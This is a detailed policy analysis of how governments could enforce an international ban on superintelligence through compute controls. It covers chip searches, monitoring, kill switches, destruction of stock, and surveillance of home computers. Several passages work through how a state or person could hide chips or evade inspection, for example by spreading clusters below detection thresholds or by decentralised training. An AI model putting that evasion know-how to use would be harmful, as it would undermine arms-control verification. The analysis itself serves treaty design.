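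Gan assumed the value that each country places on cooperating, so the exact number of months means little. In the model, compute also doubles every six months (fourfold growth a year), whereas Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in the year to November 2026. Slower growth would give the agreement more time. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, compute growth would no longer shorten the response time, and monitoring that was affordable at the start could remain so.

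## Finding, consolidating, monitoring or destroying existing AI chips

Even a few thousand hidden H100-equivalents could defeat a ban, so governments have to find the AI chips that people already own and decide whether to monitor, switch off or destroy them.

### MIRI's timetable

Scher and colleagues describe a search that starts with the largest clusters, because these could exceed the training cap soonest and are easiest to find.

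| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring in place by | Time the smallest such cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the times in the last column. If someone began a prohibited run on the first day with 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would arrive shortly before it finished. But the owner of a cluster of 900 has until day 100, and a run at the cap takes only 13 days, so they could complete seven before the deadline.

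The treaty text is stricter than this timetable, giving governments 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues offer the staged timetable because inspectors may need time to build capacity, but they acknowledge that a slower search gives states more chances to hide chips.

The first deadlines are expected to cover most of the world's AI chips, even though most clusters are small and would have later deadlines. This estimate comes from a curve fitted to data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems. The survey used public information and captured only an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputers, so the true share of chips in small clusters could be quite different.

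To meet a one-day deadline, governments would also need to start work before the treaty takes effect by tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training inspectors and preparing buildings to receive chips.

### Which methods work at each size

Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods for finding chips. These are their ratings for a government searching its own territory:

| Method | 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
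|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Sales and supply records | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Interviews and informants | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Partial | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Partial | – | – | – |
| Buy-back and storage schemes | – | Partial | Strong | Strong |
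| Black-market monitoring | – | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Sting operations | – | – | Strong | Strong |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | Partial | Partial |
| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

**Sites with more than 10,000 chips** are large buildings with their own substations, and they give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. Burying the power lines would not hide a site, because satellite images would show the construction work. A violator might instead put chips in a building that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

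Researchers can find many of these sites using public information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American sites from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents. A country that wanted to hide a site would not publish its permits, so foreign governments need ways to find sites without them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation.

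Satellites are unreliable for finding clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips, so investigators would rely more on records and people. They would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare the sales with what owners had declared. They would also interview the people who build and maintain data centres. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard clusters of about 1,000 chips would be to find.

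**From 100 to 1,000 H100s.** A cluster of 100 H100s draws around 140 kilowatts, which is normal for a commercial building. Sales records also become less reliable, since small buyers can resell or move chips. Governments therefore extend the search to start-ups and research groups, and try to persuade owners to come forward. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored building. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them in secret.

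Inspectors would recognise a cluster of 16 to 100 H100s at once, but only if they knew which building to visit. Sixteen fit in two standard servers. Buy-backs, stings and black-market investigations are still useful because they target the owner or the sale instead of the building. Someone who bought chips before the treaty, never resells them and ignores the buy-back offer can escape all three.

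Checking on another country is harder because its government may be hiding the chips. Scher and colleagues rule out sting operations abroad because they would raise serious sovereignty problems, and rate buy-backs as only partly useful. They rate whistleblowers and supply records as strong at every size, since even a secret state project needs staff and probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

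These ratings are judgements that nobody has tested in a real search. They still show why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Decentralised training strengthens the case for tracking because it needs no site large enough for a satellite to notice.

### What happens to consolidated chips

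The MIRI draft would let owners keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. If an American owner refused, the US government could take the chips under its constitutional power to acquire private property for public use, provided it paid compensation.

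Each country would give the treaty's technical body a register of its chips, with their locations, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that owners could not report working chips as broken and then use them elsewhere.

Inspectors would also monitor what the chips do. They could install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could ask operators to declare every job, and rerun some jobs themselves to check that the results match. If they still couldn't rule out prohibited work, the chips would have to stay off.

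*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls one version of this "compute accounting". The operator accounts for enough of the chips' time to show that too little remains for a prohibited run. A cap as low as MIRI's makes this very demanding:

share of time that must stay unexplained for a violation = chip-days needed to reach the cap ÷ (number of chips × days)

An H100 running at half its theoretical 8-bit speed would take about 11,700 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. A facility with 100,000 H100s supplies 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, so one prohibited run of that size would use 0.4% of the month's total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the facility's work each month. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, a prohibited run would take about a third of the facility's time for a year, which would be much easier to notice.

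### Telling training from inference

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. When a model answers questions, little data has to leave the group of chips that runs it. At 4 bytes per token, a group that produces a million tokens a second sends out 4 megabytes a second. Conventional training across several groups moves far more. At that speed, sending one 18-gigabyte set of corrections to a model's 9 billion parameters would take 75 minutes.

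*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. This arrangement would prevent efficient conventional training across the whole data centre but leave text inference almost unaffected. It needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code.

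However, 128 H100s with no outside connection could complete a run prohibited by MIRI's cap in about 91 days. To prevent this, the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to monitor activity inside them. Decentralised training methods weaken the bandwidth limit further. The 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B would cut the 75-minute exchange to about half a minute, and the groups would exchange corrections only once every 30 steps. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without obstructing legitimate work.

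Inspectors could also detect training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Even if operators were honest, at 95% accuracy it would misclassify 500 of every 10,000 jobs, so inspectors would need a second method to check which detections were correct.

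Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise, because it consists mostly of running the model and may look like ordinary use until the developer updates the weights. Scher and colleagues point out that checking whether anyone is training a new model is much easier than checking how people use an existing one. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models now do a significant share of AI research, so inspectors would probably have to monitor inference too.

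### How ready on-chip mechanisms are

Chips that could report their location and workload, or be shut down remotely, would reduce the need for inspectors. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Location checks by software | Near term |
| Counting a chip's operations in tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research and development |
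| Off switches built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Starting a training run only with several governments' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever answered is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several dozen servers could cover the world, and Ansari cites an estimate that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

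The answer is trustworthy only if nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. Anyone with the key could answer from an approved location while the chip ran somewhere else. Most existing chips would also need new firmware, which a smuggler could refuse to install. If a chip was on a register, inspectors would at least know from the lack of an answer that it was missing.

Off switches would be harder to build. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential part. Each circuit must regularly receive a coded permission, and the chip stops working when the permissions run out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but no working prototype exists, and designing and manufacturing new chips takes years.

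Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the mechanisms. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years. They hope engineers could then add the mechanisms to existing chips within one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. A ban that began now would therefore depend on inspectors for at least its first few years.

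To monitor AI chips, the US government has relied more on paperwork than on features built into them. According to Scott Alexander's essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, rules introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and ensure that those customers do the same for their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify that the chips will be physically secure, and an outside laboratory must test the chips' performance. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a congressional committee has urged Congress to pass, would also require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

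Nvidia objects to compulsory controls inside chips, arguing in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. This helps honest owners manage their data centres, but smugglers would leave it off. Nvidia's security objection is stronger against an off switch than against a location check, because a hacker who takes over a location check can't use it to shut down a data centre.

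### Monitoring, switching off or destroying the stock

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the ban would need to build the prohibited system. If the chips still exist, the final training run could be short. The table assumes that all the chips work together at half their theoretical 8-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents available | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Time to perform 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
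| 100,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 1.5 million (the largest site today) | 19 hours | 78 days |
| 15 million | 2 hours | 8 days |

The violator would also need time for experiments, unless it had already found a suitable method. Even so, a government that took over its country's data centres could probably finish within months. Monitored use keeps today's AI services available, but it protects people only if other countries notice a violation and act on it within that time.

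Switching the chips off makes violations much easier to notice. Sixteen H100s use 22 kilowatts, which would be conspicuous in a building that should be using almost no power. Nobody would notice that in a working data centre with 100,000 H100s, which draws about 140 megawatts. Inspectors could also seal the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

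If the chips were switched off, people would lose the AI services that run on them. This would also add little to breakout time, because a government that expelled the inspectors could restore the power within days. Moving the network equipment or power supplies to another country would delay a restart longer. Scher and colleagues propose switching chips off mainly as a fallback for those that inspectors can't yet monitor properly.

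Destruction could lengthen breakout time far more. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. Destroying only the chips would achieve little, because the world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate factories could replace it in about nine months.

The ten-year figure also depends on the assumption that algorithms don't improve. If they become 1.5 times as efficient each year, a dangerous system would need only about 1/58 as much computation after ten years, and a country could build it with far fewer new chips.

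Compensating owners for 40 million destroyed H100-equivalents would cost about $1 trillion at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, although newer chips provide the same speed for less. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying chips because they believe governments can track them and verify their use, so the longer breakout time isn't clearly worth the loss. That judgement depends on the monitoring methods working, and many of them are unfinished.

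### The dispute over Plan A

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger argued for destroying AI chips in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. Governments would buy out the companies that make advanced AI hardware and pay people to hand in chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also have to monitor specialists from the industry, in case some resumed their work in secret. Krueger argues that consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. He thinks this would be less intrusive than the alternative, in which dangerous AI gets cheaper and governments monitor more and more people to stop it.

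The AI Futures Project took the opposite approach that July in Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), also by Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They would then move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring the data centres to take one to two years, less than the estimates for new on-chip mechanisms.

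Plan A would deal with the short breakout time by letting the United States and China disable each other's chips. As Forethought describes the arrangement, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending them coded messages. China's data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would depend on messages from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other could withhold the messages and destroy the data centres. Until the coded messages are ready, the countries would use cruder kill switches.

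Some people who admire the plan would still prefer a shutdown. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who use AI to study AI safety to reach wrong conclusions and continue when they should stop. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut AI development down. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but doesn't recommend one, because it thinks a shutdown agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for.

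In the online discussion, a commenter proposed destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that equip them. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that any chips nobody found would then matter more. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage while its rivals had hundreds of millions, but it could be the most powerful AI project in the world if they had destroyed theirs.

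This is a good argument against destroying chips before a thorough search. It is a weaker argument for keeping them all, because a large lawful stock helps against a secret project only if its owners use it to advance AI themselves. Plan A calls for this, under supervision, but a ban on superintelligence does not.

Forethought doubts that the threat to disable chips would work. A country might break the deal for days before its rival noticed, or secretly remove the shutdown mechanism and put troops around its data centres. The victim might also decide not to respond. For example, if China destroyed America's chips, it would expect to lose its own, and the United States could already have copied its most advanced models elsewhere.

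China would have a further reason to hesitate. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in storage that the rival can't destroy, in proportion to the shares they held before the deal. Forethought calculates that China would have about half as much computation as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides carried out their threats. The threats would also have to cover factories and robots, because a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. Carrying them out could therefore destroy much of both economies.

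In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. He adds that making data centres deliberately vulnerable would not necessarily make the agreement stable, because it could tempt a country to strike first or seize them.

Destroying chips under a ban would avoid this problem because it would happen once, in peacetime, with both sides watching. It would require as great a sacrifice as the threat Plan A needs leaders to carry out during a crisis, but they would make that sacrifice at the start, when political support is probably strongest. It would also leave fewer chips for a later government to use if it changed its mind.

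### Chips that nobody finds

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents falls within that range. Some of those chips probably sit in large data centres that inspectors could find, so fewer would stay hidden than were smuggled.

A government that expected a treaty could also hide chips deliberately. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI computing power China could divert without giving the United States clear evidence, if it began a competent effort a year before the deal. The project is 80% confident that the amount would be between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Alexander's figure of 1.5% hidden is just above the top of that range, though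 the project says its members disagreed and remain very uncertain.

The plan assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. An earlier deal would leave fewer chips to hide. If the same percentages applied to a stock of 40 million, which is closer to today's, the range would be 40,000 to 560,000.

Alexander reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. According to a comment explaining the estimate on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computation that leading AI companies had before the deal, and would struggle to stay secret. The estimate depends on research needing many large experiments. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in one of the plan's scenarios could complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in under eight months. A violator could therefore need only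 a year or two if it already knew how to build the system or learned how from published research.

Hiding 500,000 chips while they run would be difficult. If they were H100s, they would draw about 700 megawatts with cooling. To keep every site below 1,000 chips, where satellites are least useful, the violator would need more than 500 sites, each with its own staff and electricity supply. But newer chips would use less power for the same speed, and a violator could keep most of its chips switched off in storage until it was ready to break the ban openly.

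Hidden chips eventually wear out. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last only a few years, but companies often replace chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so a violator with no alternative could use its chips for longer. The failure rate in a hidden cluster is unknown. The next table shows how many of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be left after ten years without replacements.

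| Chips lost each year | Left after ten years | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Time to perform 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 174,000 | 7 days | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 54,000 | 22 days | 6 years |
| 30% | 14,000 | 83 days | 23 years |

A violator without spare parts could keep more servers running by combining working parts from broken machines. Suppose a server needs all eight of its chips, and each chip has a 10% chance of failing in any year. After five years, only about 1.5% of the servers would still have eight working chips. By moving working chips between servers, technicians could keep about 59% of the servers running. Fans, power supplies and network equipment also fail, but they are ordinary products that a violator could probably keep buying.

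Chip ageing therefore helps a ban most when the dangerous system needs a lot of computation and the violator keeps its chips running, since stored chips would probably wear out more slowly.

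## Extending enforcement to personal computers

If algorithms keep improving, the limit on unmonitored hardware will eventually fall below the speed of computers that people own at home. Many people expect a compute-based ban to fail at that point. *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, an introduction to a podcast interview with Lennart Heim, says that tracking every dangerous computer would by then be "both impractical and invasive". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar view by arguing that each further increase in computation adds less ability, so developers with little hardware can get close to the frontier. Governments would then need to do far more monitoring or control something other than total compute.

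Scher and colleagues at MIRI say that it is unclear whether governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. *Why a research ban?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that the necessary measures would be onerous and fail sooner.

How far this is true depends on which computers the limit has reached. If algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year, the limit will fall below the speed of a top gaming card (about a fifth of an H100's) five or six years before it falls below a basic laptop's. Governments would therefore have to enforce the limit on a few million enthusiasts well before everyone else.

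### How many machines a violator would need

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander cites a reassuring estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. People use roughly 5 billion smartphones and 1.5 billion personal computers, so that would be 325 to 650 million devices. Alexander thinks that not even the Chinese government could use that many in secret.

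The largest models take up to about 10^27 FLOP to train, a thousand times MIRI's cap. If the number of devices needed fell in proportion to the compute, a training run at the cap would need only 325,000 to 650,000 devices. Better algorithms would also reduce the number. If their efficiency improved 1.5 times each year, matching today's frontier models would take 6 to 11 million devices after ten years. Plan A might make such a run easier, because it would require AI companies to publish their research, which a violator could read. Alexander explains that publication would prevent a few companies from holding all the power.

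Violators would also do better with gaming cards than with phones, since 75 top cards come close to MIRI's cluster limit.

*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from the same online supplement, accepts a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person, which would allow 37 of these cards. Its reasoning is that everyone dies if the limit is too high, while a limit that is too low only hampers a few people's projects. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the limit. This argument gets weaker as the limit falls, because a limit below the computing power of one gaming card would affect millions of people, and one below that of a laptop would affect nearly everyone who owns a computer.

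### From sales records to home inspections

Governments could control home hardware in at least six ways, listed here roughly from least to most intrusive. The numbers of people and devices are rough estimates.

| Control | Who or what it affects | What it would detect | What owners would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering sales of powerful cards | A few million buyers | One buyer collecting many cards | Nearly all their privacy, and full use of the card |
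| Capping the speed or memory of new chips | About 40 million desktop graphics cards a year | Nothing, since it works by prevention | All their privacy, and any program, but slower |
| Licences that expire unless renewed | 200 million computers with gaming cards | Cards that have disappeared | Most of their privacy, and any program while the licence lasts |
| Software that reports workloads | 1.5 billion personal computers | Long training runs | Any program, but little privacy |
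| Remote-only computing | 1.5 billion personal computers | Prohibited jobs on rented machines | Little privacy, and only the programs a provider allows |
| Inspection of homes | 2.3 billion households | Hidden hardware | Full use of permitted computers, but no privacy at home |

**Registering sales** could work like American controls on addictive medicines, which Alexander compares with Plan A's rules for data-centre chips. Pharmacies must register with the government and enter every sale in a database. A month's supply of the anti-anxiety drug Xanax still costs only $14, though doctors and patients face paperwork and occasional shortages. A register of graphics cards would reveal a buyer with 75 of them, but it would miss private resales and cards that people already owned. Film studios, universities and gaming cafés also buy cards by the dozen, so most alerts would be false alarms that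 a visit could settle. Once the limit fell below one card, the register could no longer be used to pick out suspects, because every owner would be over the limit.

**Expiring licences** would make a card stop working unless it regularly received a coded permission, as in some designs for data-centre chips. The authorities would learn which cards had disappeared, but not what the others were doing. If 200 million cards needed monthly renewal and one renewal in a thousand failed by mistake, innocent owners would lose access to their cards 2.4 million times a year.

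The licensing authority would also be able to disable private computers, and a government could use that power against its critics. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns of a similar danger between countries. A bloc that designed the licensing mechanism for another bloc's chips could deliberately build flaws into it, then exploit them to restrict the chips in unexpected ways.

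**Reporting software** would look for training directly, and false alarms would be a much bigger problem:

share of alarms that are real = violators detected ÷ (violators detected + innocent owners × false-alarm rate)

The best detection method that Ansari describes for data centres is 95% accurate. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 1.5 billion personal computers, 75 million innocent owners would come under suspicion. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to one owner in 100,000 each year, and there were 100 violators and the software caught them all, it would still flag 15,000 innocent people, and only 0.7% of the alarms would be real. A false-alarm rate that low would be hard to achieve, because image generators, scientific simulations and small, lawful training runs use much the same arithmetic as prohibited training.

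A less intrusive version would report only how long a card had run under heavy load. A top gaming card would need about a year and a half of continuous use to reach a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Someone who plays games for four hours a day uses the card for the equivalent of 61 days a year, so a counter could distinguish gaming from a prohibited run without revealing what the card was running. If the threshold fell to 10^21 FLOP, a prohibited run would take only 55 days, and the counter would also flag the gamer.

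Under **remote-only computing**, people would own little more than a screen and an internet connection, and would rent everything else from monitored data centres. If 20 million people played games at once, each with the speed of a top graphics card, providers would need about 4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of today's stock of AI chips. Providers could inspect jobs without entering anyone's home, but they would also hold everyone's files. If they closed someone's account by mistake, that person might lose access to almost all computing.

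AI companies already have to decide what to report about their users. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. Alexander recounts that months earlier, OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's private conversations and banned the account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not meet their threshold, so OpenAI did not warn the police.

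**Inspecting homes** would let officials count cards reliably, but nearly all the visits would be to innocent people. If 100 of the world's 2.3 billion households were hiding a violation, inspecting a random 1% of homes each year would take 23 million visits and find one violator on average. Electricity records could help inspectors find 75 cards in one place, but a single card draws less power than many electric heaters.

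Human inspections are expensive, which limits how often governments use them. *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (2014), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes researchers who estimated that following a suspect by GPS is 28 times cheaper than using officers. They proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper. If a home visit cost $100 and a year of automatic reports cost $1 per computer, reporting software would far exceed that threshold.

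### Earlier attempts to control personal devices

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Privacy groups and security researchers objected that governments could later demand searches for other material. Apple postponed the plan the next month and abandoned it in December 2022.

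In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse material. The European Parliament opposed scanning encrypted messages, and the member states could not agree for years. In November 2025, the member states adopted a joint negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and supported voluntary scanning.

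Both plans had advantages that a search for AI training would lack. Nearly everyone supports their aim, while far fewer people would understand why prohibited training was dangerous. Software can also recognise a known image by comparing it with a database, but prohibited training has no fixed pattern to compare with.

Nvidia's limits on its own gaming cards are closer to what a ban would need. In 2021 Nvidia began halving the speed at which new cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. By May 2022, owners could mine at full speed despite the limit.

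Nvidia also limits its gaming cards to half the speed that the hardware could otherwise reach on the kind of 16-bit arithmetic commonly used in training, and this limit has held over several generations.

The US government has also limited the performance of a consumer graphics card sold in China. After its export rules stopped sales of the RTX 4090 there in 2023, Nvidia introduced a version with 11% fewer processing cores. That version stayed slower, but Chinese buyers kept obtaining the original.

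Nvidia's attempt to slow one kind of program therefore failed, while its limits on a chip's general speed lasted. This evidence is weak, since all three cases involve one company and miners had a strong financial incentive to get around the limit on mining. But it suggests that a simple cap on speed would last longer than a chip designed to block AI training.

### Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance

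The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies might justify watching everyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The paper proposes that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will probably be devastated at some point unless governments become much better at preventing dangerous acts.

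Bostrom imagines a world in which people can make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction regardless of the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. Governments could not remove such ordinary materials from circulation. Censoring the method might delay attackers, but others could rediscover it. The remaining option is to stop people while they are preparing an attack, which requires knowing what everyone is doing.

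Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" scenario describes how personal computers could be monitored. Everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. When it detects something suspicious, an official watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Encryption offers no protection because the cameras can see what people type and what is on their screens.

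Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output if the system cost $140 per person each year, a figure he uses to illustrate how cheap the technology might become. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He suggests that at this price the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes.

States would also need to build the system in advance, because setting it up would take years and someone might use a dangerous discovery within hours or days of people learning about it. Bostrom considers building the system early and keeping it mostly unused, but acknowledges that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism".

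According to Bostrom, whether surveillance could work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from harmless activity. AI training on home hardware is easier to stop than a bomb that someone can assemble in an afternoon in one respect: a run lasting weeks or months gives investigators much more time. But it is hard to distinguish from harmless activity, because from outside, a computer training an AI looks much like one running a game.

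Potential violators could be more or less common than one in a million people. Some people might train a dangerous AI without wanting destruction, because they sincerely believed it was safe. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. Until someone turns a dangerous method into a program that anyone can run, watching 8 billion people would be an extremely wasteful way to find the few who could use the method.

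Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, which for biotechnology include tracking important equipment, checking customers and improving whistleblower systems. The nearest equivalent for home computers is registering sales of powerful graphics cards, which would already cover most of the people who would be a concern at first.

### Abuse, error and permanence

Bostrom discusses objections to surveillance only briefly but takes them seriously. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who believe everything they do is recorded may become more cautious and conventional. People who want to cause harm would also have a strong reason to seek jobs inside the surveillance system.

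Technical safeguards might reduce the potential for abuse. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent organisations would have to consent before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He sees no fundamental barrier to this but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

Bostrom suggests that after nuclear attacks on a few cities, many people would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the example of the reporting software, there were 150 innocent suspects for every violator. Most of them would face only an investigation, but governments would have to justify it without a comparable disaster as evidence. Bostrom warns that without such clear evidence, the political will for strong prevention might never appear. That is likely to be a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence,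 because the first clear evidence could come too late.

Surveillance might also continue after it is no longer needed. MIRI intends its ban to end once researchers can build superintelligence safely, but a government that has installed cameras or reporting software everywhere may find other uses for them. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that a careful project started in calm conditions might prevent a worse one during a crisis. This argument for building the system early would be stronger if the careful version could reliably prevent later governments from expanding it.

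Surveillance would also have to cover every country. Bostrom argues that if a single person could cause a global catastrophe, no state could acceptably refuse surveillance on the grounds that its constitution protects privacy. People who value privacy could not move to a country that still protected it.

Bostrom explicitly gives no overall verdict on the surveillance remedy, though critics sometimes treat his argument as a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues against the remedy, but its author acknowledged in an exchange of comments that Bostrom offers one consideration in favour of surveillance, to be weighed against others.

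Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that their treaty could enable authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest keeping officials' powers narrow and having several countries share control. This is a good defence of inspecting data centres and keeping track of specialist researchers, but a much less convincing one of monitoring everyone's computers, because that would itself give a few officials enormous power.

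### Capping new hardware instead of watching its use

Capping the speed and memory of new consumer chips would be much less intrusive than monitoring how people use them. Governments would inspect a few factories instead of more than a billion computers, and nobody would have to report what they were running. A speed cap also can't lead to false accusations, although it restricts everyone who would have used the extra speed harmlessly.

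Alexander describes one way to extend enforcement to personal computers in Plan A. If production of consumer hardware were on track to reach about twice its present level, governments could limit total output and let companies trade the right to produce. They could also require new designs that can't train AI and allow unlimited production of those. At current growth rates, production would not reach that level until the mid-2030s. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, but buyers might pay a temporary tax.

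A graphics chip that can't train AI would be difficult to design. Graphics and AI both rely on very large numbers of multiplications and additions, so removing the circuits that help with training would also slow some graphics. Software that detected and blocked training would resemble Nvidia's failed limit on cryptocurrency mining. A cap on the chip's overall speed would be cruder but probably more reliable.

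The table shows how long it would take for MIRI's cluster limit to fall below the speed of a top gaming card. The middle column assumes that gaming cards improve by about 11% a year, the rate between Nvidia's two most recent top cards. The last column assumes that they improve as quickly as data-centre chips have since 2023.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Card speed frozen | Cards 11% faster each year | Cards 49% faster each year |
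|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 45 years | 22 years | 9 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 times | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A freeze would therefore do little unless governments also slowed research. If algorithms improved threefold a year, it would extend the ban by at most one year. At 1.5-fold, it would add between two and six years, and at 1.1-fold, decades. Governments could also limit new cards to a tenth of the speed of today's fastest, slightly slower than Nvidia's mid-range RTX 2060 from 2019. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, that would add another 5.7 years. People could still play the games of 2019, but many newer games and much professional software would run poorly.

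In his paper, Bostrom supports slowing technologies that make dangerous work easier to hide, such as laser uranium enrichment, which could let people make bomb material with less energy and smaller equipment. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that risk. Faster home computers pose a similar problem once algorithms are efficient enough, but they also have far more everyday uses than enriched uranium.

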